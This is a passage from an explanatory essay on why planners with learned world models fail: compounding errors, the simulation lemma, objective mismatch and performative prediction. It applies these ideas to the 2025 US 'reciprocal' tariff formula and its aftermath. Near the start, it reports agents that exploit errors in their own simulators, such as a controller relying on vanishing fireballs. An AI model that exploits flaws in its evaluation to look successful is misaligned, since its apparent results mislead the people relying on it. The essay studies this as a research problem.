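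Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called the temperature to adjust how random the simulator's predictions were. At a low temperature of 0.10, the controller survived 2,086 steps on average in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, no better than the 210 of a player who moved at random. This gap is weaker evidence of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs, because at that temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller didn't have to find an error to survive. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller scored 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the game. The extra randomness made the simulator's errors less consistent, so the controller could gain less by relying on them.

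In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how searching for longer affects a planner's plans. They used released simulators that turn camera images into lists of numbers and predict how those numbers change after each block of five actions. Using the *cross-entropy method*, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted endings were closest to the goal, and sampled the next 300 around those, repeating this for 30 rounds. After every round, they carried out the planner's current plan from the same starting point to see when the plans got better or worse.

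In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the plan's success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. By round 30, the planner's current plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier plan that worked with a final plan that failed, the model gave the failing plan the better score.

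They also found that after 10 rounds, on average 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over into their true results, but after 20 rounds only 44 per cent did. Early in a search, the candidates differ a lot in real quality, and the model's predictions separate good plans from bad ones. Later, the search shows the optimizer's curse among candidates that have become too similar. Nearly all of them are predicted to do well, and much of the remaining difference between their predictions is error.

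Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to one wrong effect belief. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with them recorded only one. The model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After the model was retrained on corrected positions, the same planner succeeded 82 per cent of the time and lost only 5 per cent of the problems it had solved. This is the replacement test from the ditch example, and the result clearly points to the wrong belief as the cause.

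Wall was an extreme case, however. Of thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. Sampling three times as many candidates per round made no significant difference to success on any of the three main tasks, so a larger search isn't reliably worse. All of these results come from simulated environments. Forbidding unusual actions would not solve the problem. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, only 3 per cent of the planned actions were outside the range of the training data, and limiting them to that range left the share of lost problems at 16 per cent. The model mispredicted the combined effect of individually ordinary actions.

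*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found practically no gap between prediction and reality when using the cross-entropy method on a maze task called PointMaze. The gap appeared with a different planner, which improves a plan by following the slope of the model's predicted distance to the goal. That planner steadily lowered the predicted distance, but the true distance didn't improve. The cross-entropy result is consistent with that of Tian and colleagues, who ran the method on PointMaze and found that it didn't lose any of the 50 problems it had solved. The method's good record in the maze doesn't carry over to Wall.

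One remedy is to collect data where the planner goes wrong. Agrawal and colleagues ran the slope-following planner's own plans in the true environment and retrained the model on the results. Success in the maze rose from 68 to 88 per cent, but it didn't change on two other tasks, and the gap between prediction and reality remained. Training the model on slightly altered inputs, chosen to make its errors as large as possible, worked better and raised success in the maze to 98 per cent. They concluded that missing data was not necessarily the cause, and that the planner also needs predictions that change smoothly as it adjusts an action. Other designers use ensembles of models or penalize uncertain predictions.

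### Small errors over many steps

A plan with many steps gives a model more chances to be wrong. Suppose the agent's route crosses twenty ditches on dry ground, and it believes that every jump is certain to succeed when the true chance is 0.95. At a single ditch, this mistake is harmless because both numbers are above 0.87. Over twenty independent jumps, however, the chance that all succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

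Suppose the payoffs now apply to the whole route, so that arriving by jumping is worth 10, a fall anywhere is worth −20, and taking a road that avoids the ditches is worth 6. With twenty ditches, the agent predicts a value of 10 for the jumping route, but the true value is about −9. Jumping is better than the road only if the chance of clearing every ditch is above about 87 per cent. At 95 per cent per jump, three ditches already lower that chance to about 86 per cent. With twenty ditches, each jump would have to succeed about 99.3 per cent of the time for jumping to be the better choice.

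These figures hold only if the jumps are independent. If falls cluster on certain days, for example because rain makes all the banks slippery, the chance of a clean run is higher than 36 per cent, even if the average success rate per jump is the same.

Learned simulators have a further difficulty because they start each prediction from the situation they predicted last. If the first prediction puts the agent slightly off course, the second starts from a situation that may never have occurred in the training data. A common remedy is to train the model on chains of its own predictions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this with a simulator for a robot arm. When trained on single predictions, the model could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones at a distance of up to five steps. Training on chains of five predictions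 extended this to ten steps, but chains of up to twenty didn't extend it any further.

### The simulation lemma

A standard theorem, the *simulation lemma*, puts a limit on how far errors can add up. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The version below follows Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, who use these conventions:

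- The agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step.
- A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a number below 1. The weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.95, for example, the effective horizon is 20 steps.
- A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. V is its expected total of weighted rewards in the real world, and V̂ is the total that the model predicts for the same policy.
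- ε_R is the largest error the model makes about the reward of any step.
- ε_T is the largest error it makes about what happens next. To measure it, one takes the difference between the true and predicted probability of each next situation and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs.

For a jump from wet ground, the model predicts success with probability 0.95 and a fall with 0.05, while the true figures are 0.40 and 0.60. The differences add up to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Half of this, 0.55, is the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome. The lemma then states that, for every policy and every starting situation,

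|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

To see where the terms come from, let E be the largest possible value error from any starting situation. Over one step, the model can misjudge the immediate reward by ε_R. It can also place a share ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next situation, and the most that a wrong situation can change the value of the remaining future is 1/(1 − γ). Even from the right next situation, the model may still be wrong by up to E about everything that follows. Since the last two errors lie one step ahead, they count γ times as much, which gives

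E ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γE.

Moving γE to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound. The square appears because the model can mispredict the next state at each of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each misprediction can affect about 1/(1 − γ) steps' worth of reward. An error about rewards doesn't change the predicted next state, so its term grows only in proportion to the horizon.

The lemma overstates the danger when the horizon is long. As Lobel and Parr explain, the argument lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead keep track of how much of the true and predicted probability still overlaps. At least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of it overlaps after t steps. If the model misplaces 5 per cent per step, this is 0.95²⁰ after twenty steps, the same 36 per cent as for the twenty ditches. The resulting bound is

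|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two bounds for a model that gets every reward right but misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step.

| γ | Effective horizon, also the highest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

Both bounds grow by a factor of about four from 10 steps to 20, as expected if they grow with the square of the number of steps. At 100 steps, the original bound allows an error nearly as large as the total possible value, while the tighter one allows about half the total. Growth with the square therefore describes the bounds well only while the accumulated error is small.

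Both bounds limit the gap between prediction and reality for one fixed policy. A planner also chooses the policy, and it can choose badly by underrating the best policy, overrating the one it picks, or both. Lobel and Parr show that the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the bound.

A more serious limitation for a planning agent is that ε_T is the model's *largest* error in any situation. The agent that practised all summer may predict jumps on dry ground almost perfectly, but its error about wet ground still sets ε_T at 1.10, so the lemma guarantees very little. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's error on the data instead. This version adds a term for how far the policy departs from the behaviour that produced the data, so its guarantee weakens as that gap grows. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points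 out that nothing keeps a planner near the recorded actions if it minimizes only the predicted distance to the goal.

### What replanning can and cannot fix

The lemma's bounds describe the worst case. To prove that their bound can't be improved, Lobel and Parr construct a world in which an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a model that predicts a small chance, at each step, of getting permanently stuck with no reward. In this example, every prediction error is irreversible and eliminates all future reward. Most real mistakes can be partly undone, particularly if the agent checks where it has ended up and makes a new plan.

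Suppose an agent that falls into one of the twenty ditches can climb out and try again. If it never replans, it completes its original plan only when it clears every ditch on the first try, which happens 36 per cent of the time. If it replans after each fall, it clears all twenty in about 20/0.95, or 21, jumps on average. Replanning stops the errors from multiplying because each new plan starts from the agent's actual position. Replanning after a fall doesn't help if the fall breaks the agent's leg.

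Tian and colleagues found that replanning helped considerably on Wall. With each search limited to 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54 per cent of the problems, and a second plan made from the new position raised this to 88 per cent. A single long search solved 39 per cent, but replanning doesn't account for the whole difference, because the 10-round limit also stopped each search before the plans began to deteriorate. On the cube task, replanning raised success only from 64 to 70 per cent.

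Replanning corrects the agent's belief about where it is, but not its beliefs about the effects of its actions. Each time an agent falls at a wet ditch and replans, it still assumes a 0.95 chance that the next jump will succeed, even though it would need about 50 attempts to cross twenty ditches on wet ground. To learn from the falls, the agent would have to compare its predictions with the results, which is called execution monitoring.

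Planners that replan frequently tend to look only a few steps ahead, to save computation and avoid accumulating errors. Alrasheed and colleagues found that this can reduce success more than the errors would. Their robot-arm tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps, but the planner looked five steps ahead and chose whatever brought the arm closest to the goal. For distant goals, planning once without feedback succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes, and replanning raised this to 30 per cent. Looking as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47 per cent, despite the longer chain of predictions. With intermediate goals five steps apart, taken from an expert's run, success reached 76 per cent.

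They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, whose predictions are perfect. With a target five steps away, the planner succeeded 92 per cent of the time. With a target twenty steps away, it succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent using the learned model. Because perfect predictions barely helped with the distant targets, the failures there came from how the planner scored its options rather than from the model. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp an object, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead and rewards closeness will reject that move, just as the short-sighted planner at the ditch rejects the footbridge.

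### Accurate models that rank badly

A planner only needs its model to rank the right action first. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* to the real world for a set of policies if it gives those policies the same values as the world would, even if its other predictions are poor. For example, a model used to plan a jump over a ditch may be value-equivalent even if it is wrong about the ditch's depth and the colour of the far bank. Value equivalence is more than a planner needs to choose well, since a model can get the values wrong and still rank the actions correctly.

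The opposite case is *objective mismatch*. Researchers usually train a model to predict accurately on average over its data, but the agent uses it to choose actions, and a model can get better at prediction without getting better at ranking actions. In the walkers' log, 95 per cent of the jumps were from dry ground. Suppose the agent can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B | Truth |
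|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on dry ground | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success on wet ground | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Average error over the log | 0.08 | 0.03 | – |
| Average value if half of all days are wet | 7.25 | 0.25 | – |

Model A is wrong about both dry and wet ground, and its average error is about three times Model B's. But an agent that uses it jumps on dry days and takes the footbridge on wet ones, which is the best it can do. Model B is perfect on dry ground, where nearly all the data lie, so anyone choosing between the models by their accuracy on the log would pick it. But its one mistake, about wet ground, lands the agent in the ditch on wet days.

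In learned simulators too, better prediction doesn't always improve planning. Alrasheed and colleagues made their predictor 81 times larger, which improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance at which it could guide a planner. Tian and colleagues recomputed some internal statistics of a simulator for a two-room navigation task called TwoRoom. Its prediction error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the planner's success rate also fell, from 77 to 76 per cent, and the share of solved problems that it later lost rose from 7 to 10 per cent. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses another study of TwoRoom, in which the planner reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. Among three saved versions of the model, those with better one-step predictions had more success on nearby goals, but the least accurate version did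 best on distant ones. The paper attributes this to the planner's objective and argues that the model had everything it needed for the distant goals.

Three versions are too few to establish a general pattern, and the result for nearby goals shows that accuracy often helps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further progress should come from changing what models learn to get right, since tighter versions of the simulation lemma would add little.

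A designer can also give the planner fewer chances to find the model's errors. Alrasheed and colleagues took a policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, had it propose eight actions at a time, and used the world model only to choose among them. The success rate over 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent. The policy was already fairly competent, so even an action the world model overrated was likely to be reasonable.

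## Plans that ignore how others will react: the 2025 tariffs

Unlike a ditch, other people may respond to what an agent does. Suppose the field belongs to a farmer who tolerates the occasional trespasser but starts to widen the ditch once he finds fresh footprints every morning. The agent has correctly measured its chance of clearing the ditch in a single jump on dry ground as 0.95. If it makes a rule of jumping on every dry day, the farmer widens the ditch and its chance drops to, say, 0.60. The value of a jump then falls from 8.5 to −2.

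The agent treats the farmer's behaviour as part of the situation, when it is partly a result of the action. In P(outcome | do(action), situation), the ditch's width today is part of the situation, but any digging that the jumps provoke is part of the outcome. A short experiment won't reveal the mistake. If the agent tossed a coin each morning for a week to decide whether to jump, it would remove any confounding but still measure about 0.95, because the farmer wouldn't have started digging by the end of the week. A government makes the same error when it pays a bounty for dead cobras without expecting anyone to breed them.

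### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem for economic policy in 1976, in an article called *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Government forecasters estimated equations from past data and used them to compare policies. In simplified form, such an equation is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, ε is chance and θ stands for the numbers that the forecasters estimated. They varied x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ partly reflects how people make decisions, and that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government follows a policy rule λ, then θ is really θ(λ), and a new rule changes the equation that the forecasters used to choose it.

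Inflation is the best-known example. In past data, higher inflation often went with lower unemployment. One explanation is that unexpected inflation leads firms to mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own product, so they hire. If a government makes high inflation its policy, people come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra hiring stops. Lucas's argument doesn't establish how much θ will change in a given case. A small policy change similar to earlier ones might leave it almost the same.

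In machine learning, Juan Carlos Perdomo and three co-authors introduced a similar idea in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. Standard methods assume that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In a performative problem, people respond to the predictions, so the distribution D(h) depends on the prediction model h in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a prediction that a patient will develop a condition, made to help prevent it. If the treatment works, the prediction turns out wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy potentially paradoxical when predictions affect outcomes.

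To see why, suppose a sign at the ditch displays a forecast f of the success rate on dry ground, and the share of walkers who jump equals f. The jumpers wear away the bank, so the actual success rate is 0.95 − 0.25f. If the sign reads 0.95, the success rate is about 0.71. If someone corrects the sign to 0.71, fewer people jump and the rate rises to 0.77. After a few more corrections, the forecast settles at 0.76, which matches the actual rate. Researchers call such a forecast *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data it produces doesn't change it.

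However, the walkers would do better with an inaccurate sign. With a success rate of 0.76, a jump is worth 2.8, and the average over jumpers and bridge-users is about 3.6. If the sign said 0.20, it would be far too low, since the true rate would be 0.90, but the average would be 6.2. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however they influence people, but are often undesirable.

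An agent would have to know how walkers react to every possible forecast to choose the best sign. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* notes that all the methods available in 2022 for finding the best choice in such cases relied on strong assumptions about the response. A survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), says that a firm with enough influence can do well both by predicting people and by steering them. The same is true of a government as large as that of the United States, whose trading partners watch what it does and have their own policies.

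### The formula behind the tariffs

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) explained the rates in a short note, *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. The note defines a reciprocal tariff as the rate needed to balance trade between the United States and one trading partner.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | USTR's basis for it |
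|---|---|---|---|
| m | US imports from the country | 2024 figure | Census Bureau data |
| x | US exports to the country | 2024 figure | Census Bureau data |
| ε | Percentage change in imports when import prices rise by 1 per cent | 4, with a minus sign understood | Studies that found 3 to 4, although recent evidence suggests about 2 in the long run |
| φ | Share of a tariff that shows up in import prices | 0.25 | Earlier tariffs on China had little effect on retail prices |

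A tariff increase of Δτ raises import prices by φΔτ, which changes imports by Δτ·ε·φ·m. This change is negative because ε is negative. Trade balances when the new level of imports equals exports:

m + Δτ·ε·φ·m = x.

Solving for the tariff gives

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε·φ·m).

Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that the two parameters cancel, because 4 times 0.25 is 1. The tariff is then the deficit divided by imports. For example, the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024 and had a deficit of about $295 billion, which gives 67 per cent. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's 'Reciprocal' Tariff Formula Is All About Trade Deficits* (2025) reported that the administration halved the result to get what it called a discounted rate. China's rate was therefore 34 per cent. Countries with a low result, or none, got a minimum of 10 per cent.

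The value of φ is open to challenge even if one accepts the formula. USTR defined it as the effect on import prices but supported it with evidence about retail prices. An importer can pay nearly all of a tariff at the border while the shop price rises much less, because that price also covers rent, wages and profit. *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that the calculation contained an error. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, reports that the institute corrected φ from 0.25 to 0.945. This would cut the rates by about three quarters and bring the highest to below 14 per cent.

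USTR explicitly assumed that persistent trade deficits result from tariffs and other factors that prevent trade from balancing, and that tariffs work by directly reducing imports. It also assumed that exchange-rate effects and knock-on effects in the rest of the economy were small enough to ignore. The note doesn't mention retaliation, but its formula only works if there is none, because US exports (x) stay at their 2024 value whatever tariff the United States imposes. The one reaction USTR anticipated was that exporters might send goods through countries with lower tariffs, and it suggested that higher minimum rates might be needed to discourage this.

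The formula also replaced a more direct way of measuring foreign barriers. According to Treasury & Risk (2025), a presidential memorandum of 13 February had ordered a study of other countries' tariffs, taxes, currency policies and other obstacles to trade. USTR considered it "complex, if not impossible" to work out the effect of each policy and used the deficit as a stand-in for all of them. But a deficit can have other causes. A poor country may sell Americans a lot of coffee and buy few American aircraft, even if neither country has trade barriers.

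### If the partner responds in kind

Suppose the United States imports goods worth 100 from a partner and exports goods worth 60 to it. The formula gives a tariff of (100 − 60)/100, or 40 per cent. If the tariff cuts imports by 40 per cent and nothing else changes, imports fall to 60 and trade balances.

If the partner imposes the same tariff with the same effect, US exports fall from 60 to 36, so a deficit of 24 remains, and total trade drops from 160 to 96. A planner that then recalculates the formula gets 24/60, again 40 per cent. The table shows what happens if both sides keep adding tariffs that cut the remaining trade by 40 per cent each time.

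| | Imports | Exports | Deficit | Total trade | Further tariff from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 40% |
| After one round | 60 | 36 | 24 | 96 | 40% |
| After two rounds | 36 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 57.6 | 40% |
| After three rounds | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 34.6 | 40% |

The deficit shrinks only because trade shrinks, and it stays at 40 per cent of imports. If imports and exports always fall by the same percentage, they become equal only when both reach zero. The planner has up-to-date figures in every round but keeps its mistaken belief about what its actions do, like the jumper who replans after each fall.

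A partner's response may be milder and cut US exports by only 20 per cent, to 48, leaving a deficit of 12. If the partner instead offers to buy more American goods, a tariff below 40 per cent is enough to balance trade. A government that only wanted a smaller deficit, and didn't mind losing the trade, could count the first round as a success.

Economists already had models that could include such reactions. Winchester (2025) used a global model of production, trade and consumption to estimate the effects of tit-for-tat tariffs. Giesecke and Waschik (2025), in *Modelling the Economic Impact of U.S. Tariffs Announced in March-April 2025*, simulated the tariffs with and without retaliation. *Making America Great Again?* assumes that foreign governments choose the retaliation that is best for them, and estimates that US welfare falls by up to 3.4 per cent. These results also depend on assumptions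 about how governments and buyers behave, but the assumptions are explicit and readers can change them.

### Exchange rates, third countries and saving

Even if no partner retaliates, American exports may still fall. When Americans buy fewer foreign goods, they sell fewer dollars to pay for them, which tends to raise the dollar's value. A stronger dollar makes American exports more expensive abroad and imports cheaper at home, and both changes counteract the tariff's effect on the trade balance. Tariffs on parts and materials also raise costs for American manufacturers that export.

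The formula treats each partner separately, but buyers can switch between them. In the example, imports from the partner fall by 40. If American buyers replace 30 of that with goods from a third country, the balance with the first partner improves by 40 but the overall balance improves by only 10. If the formula were applied to the third country the following year, the larger deficit there would result in a higher tariff.

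The overall balance also has to satisfy an accounting identity. Leaving aside cross-border income and transfers,

exports − imports = national saving − national investment.

A country that invests more than it saves gets the difference from abroad by importing more than it exports. A tariff can change the overall trade deficit only if it changes saving or investment. Tariff revenue adds to national saving if the government uses it to borrow less and households don't save less in response, and a tariff that causes a recession reduces investment. The Tax Foundation, a research group, may therefore go slightly too far in concluding that tariffs can't be used to target the overall deficit. USTR's calculation leaves out the effects on both saving and investment.

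### What happened to trade

Winchester noted in April 2025 that Canada, the European Union and China had all said they would respond in kind. China matched the 34 per cent rate within two days and had raised its tariff to 125 per cent by 11 April, as the two governments responded to each other's increases. The European Union prepared counter-tariffs and then suspended them. Canada had already imposed duties in response to earlier American tariffs, and later removed many of them. Most other partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, negotiated instead. The missing retaliation term therefore did little harm for most countries, but China, which did retaliate, was the country with which the United States had its largest goods deficit.

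The official figures for 2025 come from *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). The 2024 column is calculated from the changes reported there, and the accounting for the country figures differs slightly from that for the totals.

| Deficit, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods, China | 295.5 | 202.1 | −93.4 |
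| Goods, Taiwan | 73.8 | 146.8 | +73.0 |
| Goods, Vietnam | 123.5 | 178.2 | +54.7 |
| Goods, all countries | 1,215.4 | 1,240.9 | +25.5 |
| Goods and services, all countries | 903.5 | 901.5 | −2.1 |

The deficit with China fell by almost a third. Imports from China fell by 30 per cent, but American exports to China fell too, by 26 per cent. If exports had stayed at their 2024 level, as the formula requires, the same fall in imports would have cut the deficit to about $165 billion instead of $202 billion. Because imports and exports fell by similar percentages, the deficit was still 66 per cent of imports, compared with 67 per cent the year before. Applying the formula again would therefore have given almost the same tariff, as in the arithmetic example.

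The deficits with Taiwan and Vietnam together grew by more than the deficit with China shrank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed this to trade diverted from China. Diversion probably explains only part of it, especially for Taiwan, a major producer of the hardware that AI companies buy. Imports of computers from all countries rose by $101 billion in 2025, and much of that demand would probably have existed without tariffs.

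The overall deficit hardly changed in 2025, but it was high early in the year and lower later. Businesses rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect, and then bought less. In the last three months of the year, the monthly deficit averaged $33 billion less than a year earlier. The early rush also makes the first months of 2026 look good by comparison. The deficit for January to July 2026 was 29.6 per cent below that of the same months in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). For January to September, the reduction was only 12.2 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Deficit Narrows in September as Imports Set Records* (2026).

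By autumn the deficit was well above its level a year earlier. It was $105 billion in September, and The Business Times' *US trade deficit narrows slightly in September; imports hit record high* reported record goods deficits with countries including Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan and South Korea. Cohen's *The U.S. trade deficit narrowed to $105.0 billion in September* put that month's deficit with China at $17.9 billion, still below the 2024 average of about $25 billion. UA.News' *US goods trade deficit rises to $149.5 billion in October* reported a preliminary goods deficit of $149.5 billion for October, more than twice the $61.4 billion of October 2025.

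### Why this is not a clean test

These figures don't show whether the tariffs affected the overall deficit, because nobody can observe what the deficit would have been in the same months without them. *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further as AI helps to lift imports* (2026) reports that imports of capital goods, which include computers, were 80 per cent higher in October 2026 than a year before, with companies spending heavily on AI. In the accounting identity, this spending raises investment, so unless saving rises equally, the deficit grows with or without tariffs, though it might have grown even more without them.

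The tariffs also kept changing. A week after the announcement, Trump suspended the higher country rates for everyone except China and left most partners at 10 per cent. Tariffs on some Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, according to the legal society ASIL, before both governments cut their rates in May. USTR's list of trade actions includes further rate changes in July, August and November, and exemptions for some farm products.

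On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law behind these tariffs didn't authorize the president to impose tariffs, according to Hickey's *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (2026). Trump signed an order that day ending certain tariffs and introduced a temporary import surcharge under a different law. Later in 2026, the administration imposed tariffs of 10 and 12.5 per cent on 60 economies. In November, it proposed further rates of 15 to 35 per cent on 14 economies, with public comments open until January 2027, according to *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), by the law firm Kelley Drye. *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, by the law firm Hunton, finds that most of the proposed rates are close to those the Court struck down.

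Defenders can therefore say that the formula was never tried. The announced rates were half what it required, most of them were soon suspended, and Cohen reports that officials blamed disruptions to their tariff plan for a rise in the deficit in August. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the overall deficit as a refutation. It is less convincing for China, because tariffs on Chinese goods were far above the formula's 67 per cent for several weeks. Those weeks directly tested the assumption that exports would stay fixed, and China's response contradicted it.

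### Other reasons for the tariffs

A mistaken formula is evidence of a mistaken plan only if the planner relied on it. The administration and its supporters also justified the tariffs as a bargaining tool, a source of revenue, a way to rebuild industry and part of a currency strategy. If one of these was the real aim, officials may have used the formula only as a quick way to fill in a table of rates, without believing that it would balance trade.

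The bargaining explanation changes the picture most, because a government that threatens tariffs to win concessions is counting on its partners to react. USTR lists agreements, frameworks or joint statements with about twenty partners, and the rates in force before the Court's ruling were often lower than the original ones. Vietnam's rate, for example, fell from 46 per cent to 20, and Japan's from 24 to 15. Both facts fit a high opening bid, but they don't establish that bargaining was the plan from the start, since a government surprised by falling markets and Chinese retaliation might also have retreated into negotiations. The number of agreements also doesn't indicate how much the concessions were worth.

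The revenue argument also depends on how people behave. In January 2025 Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, claimed that new tariffs would raise about $600 billion a year. *"Liberation Day" Tariffs Explained*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that analysts who tried to reconstruct the figure got it by applying a 20 per cent tariff to the roughly $3 trillion of goods that the United States had imported the year before. That calculation assumes that the tariff doesn't reduce imports. With the responses that USTR assumed, a 20 per cent tariff would cut imports by 20 per cent, to $2.4 trillion, and raise $480 billion. CSIS's own model, which allows for wider effects on the economy, gave $226 billion. The two official arguments also conflict, because any import that the tariff prevents helps to balance trade but raises no revenue.

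The currency argument conflicts with the formula more directly. Stephen Miran, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers when the tariffs came out, had written in November 2024 that a rise in the dollar could offset much of a tariff's effect on the prices Americans pay. USTR assumed that exchange-rate effects were small enough to ignore. If a stronger dollar offset most of a tariff's effect on those prices, imports would fall by much less than the formula predicts.

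Rebuilding industry is the hardest aim to judge by 2026. New factories take years to build, and equipping them may at first raise machinery imports. A widening trade deficit therefore doesn't show whether the industrial policy is working. But *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further as AI helps to lift imports* notes that Trump defended the tariffs as necessary both to revive industry and to shrink the trade gap.

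### Did the formula come from a chatbot?

Within a day of the announcement, people on social media posted screenshots of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok proposing a very similar formula. When users asked for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would even out trade deficits, the chatbots suggested dividing each deficit by imports. The Verge and other news outlets reported the resemblance, and some commentators inferred that officials had taken the formula from a chatbot.

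The resemblance is weak evidence that the formula came from a chatbot. Officials would probably have arrived at it whether or not they asked one, because it is the simplest solution once someone has decided to balance trade with each country by a tariff and to hold exports fixed. Users also posted the screenshots after the announcement, when they already knew what kind of answer they were looking for, and they are more likely to post a striking match than a reply that differs.

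The answers show just as little about what the chatbots would predict if someone imposed the tariffs. The users supplied the goal and asked for an easy method, and a chatbot can give one while predicting that it will fail. To find out what a chatbot predicts, a user would have to ask about the tariffs' effect, for example what happens to a deficit of 40 when the partner responds with the same tariff.

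## Why wrong beliefs can survive experience

An agent learns what an action does by taking it, but it takes the action only if it already expects a good result. Experience therefore quickly corrects some mistaken beliefs about what actions do, but it never corrects the mistaken belief that an action will turn out badly, because the agent never tries that action.

Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that a jump from wet ground succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. A fall is 12 times as likely at the lower rate (60 per cent against 5 per cent), so one fall raises the agent's probability for the lower rate from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, and a second fall in a row raises it to 59 per cent. The agent then estimates that a jump succeeds 62 per cent of the time. Jumping is better than taking the footbridge only if that figure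 is above 87 per cent, so the agent stops jumping.

Now suppose a second agent makes the opposite error and is 99 per cent sure that a jump from *dry* ground succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 95. It always takes the footbridge, so it gets no evidence about jumping and its belief doesn't change. The first agent lost 52 points, compared with taking the footbridge, by falling twice. The second agent loses an average of 2.5 points per crossing by not jumping, so after 21 crossings it has lost as much without experiencing anything it would recognise as a failure.

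Bad luck can produce this second error in an agent that started out nearly right. Suppose many agents are 90 per cent sure of the true rate on dry ground and allow a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.40. They all jump, and one in twenty falls on the first try. An agent that falls raises its probability for the 0.40 rate to 57 per cent and gives up jumping for good, while the others keep jumping and collect more data. Among agents with long experience, we should therefore expect more mistaken pessimists than mistaken optimists, even if every agent reasons correctly. The optimizer's curse favours mistaken optimism, because it leads planners to choose overrated actions, but they then collect data about those actions.

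### A ritual, a bounty and endless switching

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give a formal account of when an agent stops learning. In their framework, a fixed set of equations determines what happens each day, apart from some outside conditions that may vary at random. The agent doesn't know the equations, so it assigns probabilities to several candidate sets, called causal models. An action sets some variables and lets the agent observe others. The agent values an action by

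today's utility + δ × (the value of continuing tomorrow with whatever it has learned),

where δ is a number below 1. It will therefore give up some utility today for information, provided it thinks there is something to find out.

A *steady state* is a pair of a belief and an action that sustain each other. Given the belief, no other action has a higher value, and what the agent observes after taking the action leaves the belief unchanged, so the agent keeps taking the same action. Bayes' rule is undefined when something happens that the agent considered impossible, so Halpern and colleagues also give the agent fallback beliefs for that case.

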